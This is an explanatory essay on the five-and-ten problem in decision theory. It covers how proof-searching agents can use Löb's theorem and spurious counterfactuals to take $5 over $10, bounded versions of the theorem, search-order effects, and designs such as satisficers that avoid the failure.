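# Spurious counterfactuals and the five-and-ten problem: which kinds of agent have it

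## The problem, and four tests for recognising it elsewhere

The five-and-ten problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose among its options. An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It wants only money, there is no catch, and it knows everything about the situation, including how it works itself. It should take the $10, but some reasonable-looking designs for such an agent take the $5 because of a valid argument about what they will do.

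The problem became known through computer programs that choose actions by searching for mathematical proofs about their own actions. These programs are far too slow for practical use, so the main question is which other agents have the problem. It may come from using formal proof for a task it is poorly suited to, in which case other agents are safe. Or it may be able to affect any agent that predicts its own behaviour and lets the prediction influence how it evaluates its options. In that case, programs that learn from rewards and language models that reason in text before acting could both have it.

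### How an agent can reason itself into the $5

One version of the puzzle needs no formal logic. It appears in *5-and-10*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the web forum where much of this work was first published. The agent reasons, "Suppose I take the $5. I always choose the most money, so the $5 must be more money than the $10, and I should take it." The mistake is easy to see here, since the same reasoning would recommend the $10 to an agent that began by supposing it took the $10. But this version already has the important feature of the problem, which is that the agent infers what the options are worth from an assumption about its own choice.

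In a stricter version, the agent works out from its own code that it will take the $5. "I take the $10" is then false, and in formal logic a false statement implies anything, so the agent may correctly conclude that if it takes the $10, it gets $0. It compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5, which makes the opening step true. The argument is circular, but surprisingly, for some agents every step holds, and nothing outside the agent has to make it reason this way.

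Readers of the puzzle can simply compare the two bills because they stand outside it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains why this matters. From outside, the payoff is a function of the action: put in "ten" and out comes $10. Seeing it that way requires first dividing the world into the agent and everything else, with the agent's action left open as an input, and Demski and Garrabrant consider that division most of the work. Someone playing a video game doesn't have to do this work, because the player is not in the game. An embedded agent, meaning one that is part of the world it reasons about, does. Its action is one more fact about that world, and a capable reasoner may deduce it like any other fact. Once the agent has done so, asking what the other action would bring means asking about something it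 knows will not happen.

### "If", proof and Löb's theorem

The strict version depends on how formal logic treats the word "if". In formal logic, "if A then B" is a material conditional, which is false only when A is true and B is false. So it is true whenever A is false. For a man who spent all of Tuesday at home, "If I went to the office on Tuesday, the office was on the moon" is true as a material conditional, because he did not go. "If I went to the office on Tuesday, the office was in its usual place" is also true, and the two do not contradict each other.

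In daily life, people mostly use "if" to mean something other than the material conditional. "If I had gone to the office on Tuesday, I would have met my boss" is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened. It can be false even though the speaker stayed at home, because the boss may have been away. An agent seems to need counterfactuals to choose well. For an agent that takes the $5, the material conditional "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true, and so are the versions that end in "$10" and "a million dollars". Only the "$10" version is correct as a counterfactual.

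The agent's case is also harder than that of the office worker, who could have gone to work in a world much like this one. A program with fixed code and fixed inputs can return only one answer, and its returning any other is as impossible as seven being even. Demski and Garrabrant therefore ask for "counterlogicals", a way to reason about what would follow from a logical impossibility, and note that this requirement rules out most existing accounts of counterfactuals.

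These proofs are usually in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. A statement is provable in PA if a finite series of permitted steps leads to it from the axioms. A statement about numbers can be true without being provable. PA is useful here because logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so some PA statements amount to "this program returns 5" or "PA proves such-and-such". A program can also search for PA proofs about itself by using quining, a technique that lets a program refer to its own source code.

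Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, concerns statements of that self-regarding sort. If PA proves "if P is provable, then P", then PA proves P. With □P for "P is provable", the theorem reads

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P.$$

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if P is provable, then P" only for statements P that it also proves. This is surprising because anyone who trusts PA believes that whatever it proves is true, and so would expect PA to prove "if P is provable, then P" for every P, including false ones.

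A self-fulfilling rumour gives some of the intuition. Suppose people in a town hear that the bakery will sell out by noon. If everyone is sure of it, everyone comes early and the bakery sells out. That still gives them no reason to believe the rumour, since they could just as well settle on the opposite belief. In PA, however, proving that a proof of P would make P true is enough to guarantee that a proof of P exists.

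"The $10 is worth nothing" resembles the rumour, because an agent that proved it would take the $5 and so make it vacuously true. Löb's theorem can then supply the proof. A valid proof of "if I take this action, the payoff is low" is called a spurious proof when it relies on the fact that the agent does not take the action. The wider term, used where no formal proof is involved, is spurious counterfactual, a claim about what would follow from an action that misjudges the action because the agent does not take it. Demski and Garrabrant stress that in the proof-based case, neither more thinking nor more learning removes the error.

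### Where the problem came from

The puzzle grew out of attempts to turn updateless decision theory (UDT) into a working program. In UDT, proposed by Wei Dai, an agent does roughly whatever its earlier self would have committed to. Programming such an agent requires defining what it means for a deterministic program to be able to do more than one thing. Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, offered a definition in August 2010 in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. His agent has its own source code and the world's. It searches for proofs, up to a set length, of statements of the form "the agent returns action A implies the world returns payoff U". It then takes the action with the highest payoff among the statements it has proved.

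Most of the statements this agent proves have false premises, since it returns only one action. Slepnev noticed this but argued that it should do no harm. If the agent could prove an absurdly high payoff for some action, it would take that action, so the premise would be true and PA would have proved a falsehood. This is a good argument against payoff claims that are too high, but it doesn't exclude ones that are too low, because the agent doesn't take an action it underrates, and the premise stays false.

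A reader came close to identifying this gap in the first comment under the post, noting that Slepnev's argument shows that the chosen action yields the payoff the agent proved it would, but doesn't show this for the action the agent passed over. The commenter did not expect this to make the proof-search agent go wrong, but thought it would affect a related agent that asks a subroutine how probable various statements are and maximises expected payoff. Suppose action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. A bad subroutine gives 99% probability to both "action 1 implies a payoff of 1" and "action 2 implies a payoff of 5". The agent takes action 2, and both statements come out true, so scoring the subroutine on its truthfulness would never catch the fault. The worry about agents that use probabilities is therefore about as old as the worry about agents that use proofs, which is some reason to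 doubt that proof search is the only source of the problem.

In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2012), credits Benja Fallenstein with seeing that spurious proofs threaten UDT. Others had asked for a concrete case, and this post of 25 March 2012 supplied one. Its agent follows any valid proof that a certain action is best, and the proofs come from a separate program that searches only for a spurious one. The agent gets 5 when it could have had 10. Slepnev warned that a designer could build a badly behaved proof searcher by accident, although a malicious one is a contrived worry.

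In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a short note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, Fallenstein diagnosed the problem more precisely, tracing it to the comparison of actions. Slepnev's agent has to assign a payoff to every action, including the ones it does not take. An agent designed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff only has to prove that the action it takes achieves a goal. The if-then statement it relies on therefore always has a true premise, and the problem does not arise. An agent that accepts any payoff of at least $7 avoids the problem for the same reason.

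Fallenstein thought the puzzle extends beyond idealised maximisers to agents that, like real ones, rarely find the very best action. Suppose an agent has a fallback action and abandons it only for something provably better. It still has to compare actions. If its fallback is to take the $10, it can prove that if it takes the $10, it gets $1. It then switches to the $5, which makes the proved claim true.

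### What the puzzle is for

*Embedded Agency* brought the problem to a much wider readership. Demski and Garrabrant use the case because it exposes a confusion about how any agent works out the consequences of its possible actions, not because they predict that intelligent machines will one day get into difficulties by inferring their own actions. The confusion arises even when the agent knows everything about the world and only has to pick the larger sum of money. They think that calling counterfactuals subjective, something each agent invents for itself, does not resolve the confusion, because intelligent agents in the real world are doing something when they decide, and nobody can yet say what that is.

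Humans do not seem to have any trouble taking the $10. Someone who knows that she will take it may have a ridiculous idea of what taking the $5 would involve (the survey's example is "I'd have to be blind!"), but this does her no harm, because the $5 is the worse option. The formal agent takes the $5, knows that it does, and has absurd expectations about the $10. It seems hard for a human to end up in that position, and Demski and Garrabrant infer that human decision-making contains something their formal models lack. This leaves open whether other agents that were not designed around proofs also avoid the problem.

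Opinions differ on how general the problem is. One commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* holds that spurious counterfactuals arise in the five-and-ten problem only because people tried to use the logical "if" as the counterfactual "if". The commenter considers this a quite specific bug and thinks formal systems without it should not be hard to invent. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, by contrast, describes a similar failure in agents built on logical inductors and treats the proof-based failure as another manifestation of the same problem. Logical inductors are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market among betting programs. A program that bets on what follows from an action loses nothing if the agent never takes that action, however wrong the bet may be.

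### Four tests

To decide case by case which agents have the five-and-ten problem, we need to know what would count as the same problem in an agent that doesn't use proofs. Four tests cover the features that matter.

1. Self-reference: the agent judges the option through a claim that depends on its knowledge or prediction of its own choice.
2. Undervaluation: the claim rates the better option too low.
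3. Protection from refutation: acting on the claim makes it vacuously true, or removes the evidence against it.
4. Inevitability: the failure follows whatever the agent first believed.

Self-reference, undervaluation and protection from refutation come from the general pattern that Demski and Garrabrant describe. An agent reasons about its own behaviour, wrongly judges an action to be poor, and avoids it. Avoiding the action either prevents the feedback that would have corrected the mistake or helps to make the mistaken claim true.

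The self-reference test separates the problem from plain ignorance. A diner who avoids a good restaurant because of an unfair review does not meet the test. She underrates the restaurant and never eats there to learn otherwise, but her opinion doesn't depend on any forecast of her own choices. She would hold it even if she had no idea where she was going to eat. The test is met by a man with a fine voice who never sings at parties because he reasons that, being the person he is, he would sing only if he were drunk, and would then sing badly. His low estimate of singing comes from his knowledge that he does not sing.

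Undervaluation needs stating separately because many false beliefs about untaken actions are harmless, as with the woman who would have to be blind to take the $5. The wiki entry *5-and-10* also describes a version in which the agent overvalues the $5. The agent reasons that it will never take the $5, that "I take the $5" therefore implies any payoff, however high, and that it should take the $5. Slepnev's 2010 argument rules out this inflated claim, because the agent would go on to take the $5 and its proof system would have proved something false. An agent with looser standards of reasoning might still make the mistake, but it would then have the $5 bill and could see what it was worth.

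No observation can refute the claim if it is vacuously true. But if the agent has only stopped collecting evidence, the claim is false, and trying the action once might show that. The singer, for example, could sing once while sober. The natural remedy for an agent in his position is exploration, which means taking each action some of the time regardless of its estimated value.

The inevitability test comes from Demski (2021), *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, which proposed it for Troll Bridge, a decision problem in which crossing a bridge is safe unless the agent crosses for a faulty reason. Some agents that reason logically refuse to cross whatever they believed beforehand, which is why Demski finds the refusal troubling. He contrasts them with a reinforcement learner, a program that adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. The learner faces a troll that punishes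 only exploration. If it initially rates crossing highly, it crosses, collects the reward and continues to rate crossing highly, but if its initial rating is low, it doesn't cross. Demski calls this unfortunate but less severe than Troll Bridge proper. The singer is like the learner, since he would be singing at every party if he had started with more confidence. A proof-search agent begins from axioms and has no initial ratings to vary, so for this agent the test is whether the design alone is enough to produce the failure.

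Demski adds a condition to avoid calling an agent foolish when it is only unlucky. The agent must in some sense be able to take the better option and have all go well. He imagines a harsher troll that punishes every crossing the agent cannot justify from a record of earlier successful crossings. No agent can build such a record, so every agent fails, whatever it believed at the start. But the agent is right to place a low value on crossing that bridge, so the case fails the undervaluation test.

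## An agent that proves the $10 is worthless and takes the $5

Two short programs are enough to produce the failure. Demski and Garrabrant write one for the agent, A, which chooses a bill, and one for the universe, U, which pays out whatever A chose. Each program can refer to the other's source code. The arrow stands for the material conditional.

```
A():
    for a long but limited time, look for proofs of sentences like
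        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
        with x and y each equal to 0, 5 or 10
    if one of the proofs has x > y:
        return 5
    otherwise:
        return 10

U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5:  return 5
```

The agent takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that the $5 pays more. An agent that searches for long enough always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though the $5 doesn't pay more. If the search is brief, the agent finds no proof and takes the $10.

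### The derivation, line by line

Let P be the sentence "if the agent outputs 5 the payoff is 5, and if it outputs 10 the payoff is 0". P is the sentence with x = 5 and y = 0 on the agent's list of nine, so a proof of P would make the agent return 5. The following argument is in PA and ignores the time limit on the search for now.

1. A() = 5 → U() = 5. This comes from the universe's code.
2. A() = 5 → (A() = 10 → U() = 0). The agent returns only one value, so if it returns 5, "A() = 10" is false, and a false statement implies anything.
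3. □P → A() = 5. This comes from the agent's code, which returns 5 on finding a proof of P.
4. □P → P. By line 3, a proof of P would make the agent return 5. By lines 1 and 2, both halves of P hold if it does.
5. P. This is Löb's theorem applied to line 4.
6. A() = 5. The search finds the proof of P, and the agent takes the $5.

Line 2 relies on the antecedent being false, so any number could replace the 0 there. The derivation never uses the universe program's instruction to pay 10 for an output of 10.

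Someone could accept lines 1 to 4 and still expect the agent to take the $10. P would then be false, PA would have no proof of it, and line 4 would hold only because its "if" part was false. Löb's theorem rules this out, because once PA proves line 4, it also proves P.

The agent can also prove the correct statement about the $10, that if it outputs 10, the payoff is 10. This doesn't contradict P, since both use material conditionals. But the program acts only on proofs in which x is greater than y, so the correct comparison doesn't affect its output.

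*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, a forum post that goes through the same proof, reduces the agent's program to a simpler rule. For these two programs, P is true exactly when the agent outputs 5, so "return 5 if you find a proof of P" amounts to "return 5 if you can prove that you will return 5". The post compares this to someone who plans to have a coffee unless he can prove that he will do something disastrous, in which case he will do it. The rule is obviously bad when stated this way, because a proof that you will do something is not a reason to do it, but in the five-and-ten problem it looks like a comparison of payoffs.

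The agent meets all four tests. Its estimate of the $10 depends on what it knows about its own code, and the estimate is too low, so the agent rejects the better option. Taking the $5 makes P true, so nothing the agent sees afterwards can count against P. The agent also does not start with an estimate of the $10 that might have been higher. Given PA, the two programs and enough time, it takes the $5.

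The same argument can't be reversed to prove that the agent takes the $10, a possibility readers raised under *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), a web version of the same material. The reversed argument would start from the sentence "if the agent outputs 10 the payoff is 10, and if it outputs 5 the payoff is 0". It would then need a counterpart to line 3, saying that a proof of this sentence makes the agent output 10. But the agent outputs 10 only when it has found no proof in favour of the $5, so PA would have to establish that a proof doesn't exist, whereas the original argument only involves reasoning about a proof that does. If PA proved both P and the reversed sentence, it would be inconsistent, so anyone who trusts PA can rule that out. PA itself can't, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this kind never proves its own consistency.

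Demski answers in that discussion that the asymmetry has to come from the agent's source code. If the agent looked first for proofs that favour the $10, the Löbian argument would make it take the $10. It would then choose correctly, but for a reason unrelated to the value of the bills.

### Which proof comes first

The strongest objection to the derivation concerns line 3. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a forum thread, accepts that an agent which finds a proof of P will take the $5, but doubts that the agent can prove this about itself. An agent that stops at the first useful proof might find one in favour of the $10 before it reaches the proof of P. It would then take the $10, even though P is provable. To establish line 3, the agent would have to show that no such rival proof comes earlier, and it seems unable to do that. What the agent does depends on whether its search finds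 a proof of P before it stops, not just on whether PA proves P.

The distinction is correct, but it doesn't help the agent above, because that agent stops only for proofs that favour the $5. It may well prove the correct comparison in the first second, but it will keep searching. Every proof that favours the $5 leads to the same action, so line 3 holds whatever order the proofs come in.

The author anticipates this reply in the thread and finds it unsatisfying. The author argues that an agent that looks only for one particular statement is strange, since it can only output $5 or run forever, and that we shouldn't be surprised when it does badly. The agent in *Embedded Agency* is also lopsided, but it isn't quite as hopeless, because its search has a time limit and it takes the $10 when the time runs out.

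How much this matters depends on whether anyone would build a lopsided agent by accident. Demski, replying to a similar complaint under *Decision Theory*, says that someone who hadn't heard of spurious proofs might well do so, and that something like this agent was once a serious proposal. That seems plausible, because engineers often try to make a system safe by giving it a default action and requiring proof before it does anything else. Fallenstein's agent with a fallback action works the same way. A commenter in the thread disagrees, saying that a breakdown is not at all inevitable and that people usually have to change an algorithm before they can put it to this test, which means they have broken it on purpose to learn something.

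The objection does succeed against the derivation for a more even-handed agent that accepts any proven comparison and takes whichever bill the comparison favours. For this agent, line 3 depends on the order in which it searches for proofs. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10 in the simple universe above, as Demski and Garrabrant note, because it can read the correct payoffs directly from the universe's code. With a different order, it might take the $5. So this agent fails the inevitability test as a general design, though a version with a particular search order could still be certain to take the $5.

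Every search has some order, and Demski points out that people who build theorem provers don't usually think about how that order might affect which theorems are true. They treat the proofs as a fixed collection that the program looks through. This assumption is unsafe when the theorems are about the program itself.

### Agents that can only search so far

Löb's theorem is about proofs of any length, but the agent stops searching after a while. Line 3 is therefore strictly wrong, since PA might prove P only by a proof too long for the agent to find. This leaves open whether real programs have the problem or only imaginary agents with unlimited time do.

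Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, closes most of this gap. He measures the length of a proof in characters and writes □ₖ for "has a proof of at most k characters". Let p(k) be a statement about a program with search limit k, and let f(k) be a proof length that grows fast enough with k. The theorem is

$$\vdash \forall k\,\bigl(\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k) \to p(k)\bigr) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists \hat{k}:\ \vdash \forall k > \hat{k},\; p(k).$$

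Suppose the proof system proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a short enough proof, then p(k) is true. Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

This applies directly to the five-and-ten agent. Suppose the agent has a limit of k characters, and let p(k) be the sentence P written for that agent. A proof of p(k) within the limit makes the agent output 5, which makes p(k) true, so the theorem's condition holds with f(k) = k. Above the threshold, p(k) therefore has a proof, whose length for a particular k is little more than a fixed number of characters plus some for the digits of k. For large k, the proof fits easily within the limit, so the agent finds it and gets $5 instead of the $10 it would get with a short search.

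Critch's proof also shows where the threshold comes from. He constructs a sentence ψ(k) that amounts to "if ψ(k) has a short proof, then p(k) is true". Suppose ψ(k) has a short proof. The system can verify that proof and combine the result with ψ(k) to prove p(k). If all this fits within f(k) characters, the theorem's condition makes p(k) true. This reasoning shows that p(k) is true if ψ(k) has a short proof, so it is itself a proof of ψ(k). For large k that proof counts as short, and p(k) follows. Each step takes some characters, and the threshold is the point beyond which the length limits are large enough to fit them.

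Critch's own example has a better outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Critch's program FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it finds a proof, within its limit, that the opponent will cooperate. When FairBot meets a copy of itself, each seems to be waiting for the other, and Critch reports that none of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked got the result right at first. With a large enough limit, both programs find the proof and cooperate, and each receives 2 instead of the 1 it would get if both defected. This proof is self-fulfilling in the same way as P. The agent in the five-and-ten problem therefore goes wrong because it searches for a self-fulfilling proof that loses it money, not because such proofs are bad in themselves.

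In a blog post about the result, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch concludes that infinite computing power doesn't cause this behaviour. He also suspects that the behaviour could appear in many kinds of reasoning system besides formal logic. The theorem doesn't directly support that suspicion, because every step of its proof concerns formal proofs and their lengths.

The theorem also doesn't give the size of the threshold. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) lists tracking the necessary proof lengths as an open problem. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still poses the problem of finding an explicit threshold for two copies of FairBot, and suggests starting by running small cases and recording where cooperation first appears. The published version of the theorem, in Critch's *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation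 Criterion* (2019), rests on four assumptions about the efficiency of the proof system. One is that the system can check a proof with effort proportional to its length, but *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that polynomial effort is enough. So an agent of this kind takes the $5 if its proof search is long enough, but how long it has to be is unclear.

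### A valid proof from an untrustworthy source

In Slepnev's 2012 construction, published under the name cousin_it, a separate program, Q, searches for proofs instead of the agent, and the agent follows Q's proofs if they are valid. Action 1 pays 5 and any other action pays 10.

```
U():
    if A(Q()) = 1: return 5
    otherwise:     return 10

A(proof):
    if the proof is valid and shows, for some a and u, that
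        "A(Q()) = a → U() = u, and A(Q()) ≠ a → U() ≤ u":
        return a
    otherwise: decide by some other method

Q():
    go through all possible proofs, looking for a proof of
        X = "A(Q()) = 1 → U() = 5, and A(Q()) ≠ 1 → U() ≤ 5"
    return it
```

Without the separate program Q, the agent would receive a proof about what it does on receiving that same proof, and the proof would have to contain a complete copy of itself. Q avoids this because the proof can refer to "whatever Q returns" instead.

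If X has a proof, Q finds it and passes it to the agent, which verifies it and returns 1. The payoff is then 5, so the first half of X is true, and the second half is vacuously true because the agent returned 1. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if X is provable, then X", and by Löb's theorem it proves X. Q therefore finds a proof of X, and the agent returns 1.

Checking the proof doesn't protect the agent, because the proof is valid. In a comment under the post, Vladimir Nesov says the danger arises because Q accepts only the spurious argument and the agent acts on whatever Q finds. An ordinary proof searcher would accept any proof, including the natural one that favours the $10. Q differs only in rejecting all other proofs, a sort of motivated scepticism, and that is enough to make the spurious argument's conclusion true. Nesov adds that a system like Q could argue the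 agent into doing anything.

The objection about search order doesn't apply here, because Q's conclusion is fixed in advance. But the construction includes a program whose only purpose is to mislead. Q is also very slow, because it goes through every possible proof in turn. cousin_it had tried to find a version that would write down the self-referential proof directly, but failed.

### Why spurious proofs can be the short ones

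Trying the shortest proofs first doesn't reliably protect an agent that accepts any comparison, because the correct payoffs are easy to prove only when the universe is simple. cousin_it considers a universe that runs a long, complicated computation before it pays out the 10. A natural proof that the better action pays 10 has to work through that computation. The spurious proof stays about the same length, because it shows only that the agent won't take that action, and what the universe would have done next is irrelevant. A designer could therefore end up with a spurious proof by making the innocent-looking decision to start with actions that are likely to have short proofs.

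If the long computation ends in a payoff of 0, the spurious proof instead leads the agent to take the better action, but the agent still hasn't learned anything about the alternative.

Demski and Garrabrant conclude from this that when the universe is hard enough to predict, the shortest proof will bypass it and be spurious. The 2012 discussion was more hesitant. One reader asked whether anyone could write a universe guaranteed to fool an agent that goes through proofs in order of length, and cousin_it didn't know. Another reader tried several times to write one. The obstacle was the same as in the thread about line 3. "If X is provable, then X" doesn't follow from reading the code if the agent might find a different proof earlier. If the spurious proof ruled out those earlier proofs by checking them one at a time, it would be longer than all of them.

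One attempt got around the obstacle by having the universe itself search for the spurious proof. The universe always found it, and then gave a payoff of 5 for action 1 and 0 for anything else, whichever agent was playing. But action 1 really is the best choice in such a universe, so the agent isn't undervaluing anything, and the attempt's inventor saw that this was no solution. For agents that accept any comparison, then, the argument from proof length gives a good reason to expect trouble in complicated universes, but it doesn't prove that they fail.

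A related hope was that proof length could distinguish real counterfactuals from spurious ones, because the real ones would have shorter proofs. *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* argues against a conjecture of Garrabrant's along these lines. Its agent outputs 1 if PA proves that doing so pays 10, and otherwise outputs 2. The universe pays 5 for output 2. For output 1, it pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. Since practically everyone believes PA is consistent, output 1 looks like the better choice.

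But there is a brief proof that output 1 pays nothing. The agent outputs 1 only if PA proves that this pays 10. If the agent did output 1, PA could prove that it did, and so would prove that the payoff is 10 and hence that PA is consistent. PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, so the payoff would be 0. The agent therefore outputs 2 and gets 5. The post says we should trust our intuition that output 1 wouldn't really have paid 0, rather than conclude that the example has stretched our intuitions too far.

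### Being unsure about the situation

Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent that is 95% sure it is in a five-and-ten problem can still have the usual problem within that 95%. They are replying to the common suggestion that a little doubt would solve the problem, since a real agent would never be certain of its situation.

Suppose that in the remaining 5% of cases the agent values both bills correctly. Its estimate for the $10 is then 0.95 × $0 + 0.05 × $10, or 50 cents, and its estimate for the $5 is still $5. It takes the $5, and the spurious claim remains vacuously true in the situation it thought most likely. With these values, the doubt would change the agent's choice only if the agent saw more than a 50% chance of being in a different situation.

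A reader of abramdemski and Garrabrant proposed adding doubt about the action instead. The agent would always have a tiny probability, ε, of taking the bill it doesn't favor. If it proved that the $5 pays 5 and the $10 pays 0, it would take the $5 with probability 1 − ε and expect 5 − 5ε. It would actually receive 5 + 5ε on average, because the $10 still pays 10 when the agent takes it. The claim that the $10 pays 0 would be false, so proving it would no longer make it true.

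Garrabrant first responded that this is exploration and not just uncertainty, because the agent really does take the $10 now and then. He then proposed a case in which the agent has a twin with the same code, facing the same choice, and both get nothing unless they choose alike. The agent can prove that they will match, which makes leaning towards the $10 good. If it can also prove by Löb's theorem that the twin takes the $5, then leaning towards the $10 is bad. Garrabrant assumes that an agent with two conflicting proofs defaults to the $5, so both agents take the $5, as the Löbian proof required. The small probability kept the agent from drawing such conclusions about itself, but not about its twin. The reader replied that the twin's action would also be slightly random, so the agent couldn't prove what the twin would do, and the exchange ended without agreement.

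### A self-driving car that takes the slow road

A parable about a self-driving car tries to give the problem a practical setting. The fast route would get the car to its destination at 1pm and the slow route at 2pm. The car could estimate the two times from a map, but its designers also want it to account for its own programming. If it turns left quickly and right slowly, for example, it should prefer routes with few right turns. So they give it a model of its own decision procedure and have it choose by searching for proofs.

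The car lists the nine sentences that assign an arrival time of 1pm, 2pm or 3pm to each of the two routes, and shuffles them. It searches for a proof of each sentence in turn, up to a million characters long. When it finds one, it takes the route with the earlier arrival time in that sentence. By chance, the first sentence is "if I take the fast route I arrive at 3pm, and if I take the slow route I arrive at 2pm". If the car found a proof of this, it would take the slow route and arrive at 2pm, and the claim about the fast route would be vacuously true. Since this reasoning can itself be proved, Löb's theorem implies that the sentence is provable, and the car takes the slow route.

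The car accepts comparisons in favour of either route, so the order of its search matters. Unusually, its designers made it finish with one sentence before starting on the next, so it can't find a rival proof before it has finished with the first. The sentences were shuffled, and the bad one had a one-in-nine chance of coming first, which it did. If it had come second, the car would have needed to prove that its search on the first sentence would fail, and the simple derivation would no longer work.

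In the original version of the parable, the car searched for a proof that each sentence was consistent with its model of the world. A commenter pointed out that this could never work, because a proof that something is consistent with the car's axioms would also show that the axioms themselves are consistent. By Gödel's theorem, the car can prove its axioms consistent only if they are inconsistent. The author changed the step so that the car looks for a proof of the sentence itself, and with that change the Löbian argument works in outline.

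The same commenter objected that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to a car that stops its proof search at a million characters, and the author pointed to Critch's bounded version of the theorem. That answers the objection in principle, but without a figure for the threshold, nobody can say whether a million characters is enough. If it isn't, the car fails to prove the first sentence, moves down the list to one it can prove from the map, and arrives at 1pm.

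## Proof-search agents that take the $10

Searching for proofs about its own actions is not enough to make an agent take the $5. The agents that take it all act on a proof that one option pays more than another. A program can search for proofs about its own actions without comparing options this way, and some programs that do compare them still take the $10.

### Settling for a good enough payoff

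A satisficer is an agent that accepts any payoff at or above a fixed level, such as $7 for the agent in Fallenstein's note. Anyone who trusts PA can rule out a proof that taking the $5 yields at least $7, because the agent would act on it and receive only $5. A proof that taking the $10 yields at least $7 follows directly from the universe's code, so the agent finds it and takes the $10. A spurious proof that the $10 is worthless couldn't change this, because a satisficer only looks for proofs that an action pays enough.

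A maximizer takes the action with the highest payoff, so it has to assign a payoff to every action. As with Slepnev's 2010 agent, only the payoff assigned to the action it takes has to be accurate, so the maximizer compares one reliable payoff with several unreliable ones.

Fallenstein's agent with a fallback action has the same weakness, but the danger depends on which bill is the default. An agent that defaults to the $10 can switch to the $5 because of a spurious proof. An agent that defaults to the $5 can switch only to the $10, and if it does, its claim about the $10 must be true. It can find the proof it needs from the universe's code, so with enough time it switches and gets the $10. An engineer who wanted a safe default would probably make the mistake of choosing the $10.

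A satisficer avoids all this, but somebody has to choose its level. If the level is $4, it may take either bill, and if it is $12, no action qualifies. An obvious improvement is to start with a high level and lower it until some action passes. A commenter under *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* favours a rule that amounts to this. The agent scores each action by the highest payoff it can prove the action will at least reach, and takes the action with the best score:

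$$A = \arg\max_a \,\max\{u : \Box(A = a \to U \ge u)\}.$$

This maximizer compares its options, but a vacuous proof can't lower the score of the $10. If PA proved that the agent won't take the $10, it would also prove that taking the $10 yields at least a million. The agent counts only the highest figure proved for each action, so the $10 would rise to the top of the ranking. Comparing with the untaken action is dangerous only if vacuous statements can make that action look worse.

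### Which payoff the agent tests first

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) works out exactly how search order decides the outcome for one simple kind of even-handed agent. The agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that immediately determines whether PA proves a given statement. Proof length then no longer matters, and the search order is just the order in which the agent asks its questions.

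For each action, the agent goes down a list of possible payoffs and records the first one that PA proves the action leads to. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. Ties go to the higher-numbered action, which here is taking the $10. Benson-Tilsen assumes that the payoff depends only on the action and that PA can prove each action's true payoff.

The agent always records either the true payoff or the first payoff on the list. Suppose PA proves that taking the $10 gives a false payoff. PA also proves that taking it gives the true payoff, and the two differ, so PA proves that the agent doesn't take the $10. Every claim about what follows from taking the $10 is then provable, including the first one the agent tests, so the agent records that payoff and never reaches the rest of the list.

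Let f₅ and f₁₀ be the first payoffs the agent tests for the two bills. With true payoffs of 5 and 10, Benson-Tilsen's theorem implies that

$$\text{the agent takes the \$5} \iff f_{10} < 5 \ \text{ and } \ f_{10} < f_5.$$

Löb's theorem explains the two conditions. Suppose PA proves that the agent won't take the $10. The agent then records f₁₀ for the $10, and either 5 or f₅ for the $5. If f₁₀ is below both 5 and f₅, the agent takes the $5 in either case. PA can therefore prove that if it proves the agent won't take the $10, the agent won't take it. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the agent won't take the $10. If f₁₀ isn't below both, PA would have to prove which figure the agent records for the $5, and the argument fails.

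Four cases show how much the lists matter.

| f₅ | f₁₀ | Recorded for the $5 | Recorded for the $10 | Bill taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | $10 |
| 9 | 7 | 5 | 10 | $10 |
| ∞ | ∞ | 5 | 10 | $10 |

When the lists start with 5 and 0, the agent has the original problem and meets all four tests. It proves that it won't take the $10, records 0 for that option and takes the $5.

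When both lists start with 0, the agent takes the $10. If PA proves that the agent won't take the $5, the agent records 0 for the $5 and either 0 or 10 for the $10. It settles ties in favour of the $10, so it takes the $10 either way. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore does prove that the agent won't take the $5. The agent takes the right bill but assigns the other an absurd value of 0. It gets the better bill only because the tie rule happens to favour it. If the two bills swapped payoffs and nothing else changed, the agent would end up with 5.

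When the lists start with 9 for the $5 and 7 for the $10, neither self-fulfilling argument works. If PA proved that the agent won't take the $10, the agent would record 7 for it. The agent would then take the $5 only if it had recorded 9 rather than 5 for it, and PA can't prove which it recorded. The reverse argument has a similar gap. The agent therefore records the true payoffs and takes the $10. This result also depends on the payoffs being 5 and 10. If the bills paid 8 and 100, the same lists would lead the agent to take the 8, because 7 is below both 8 and 9.

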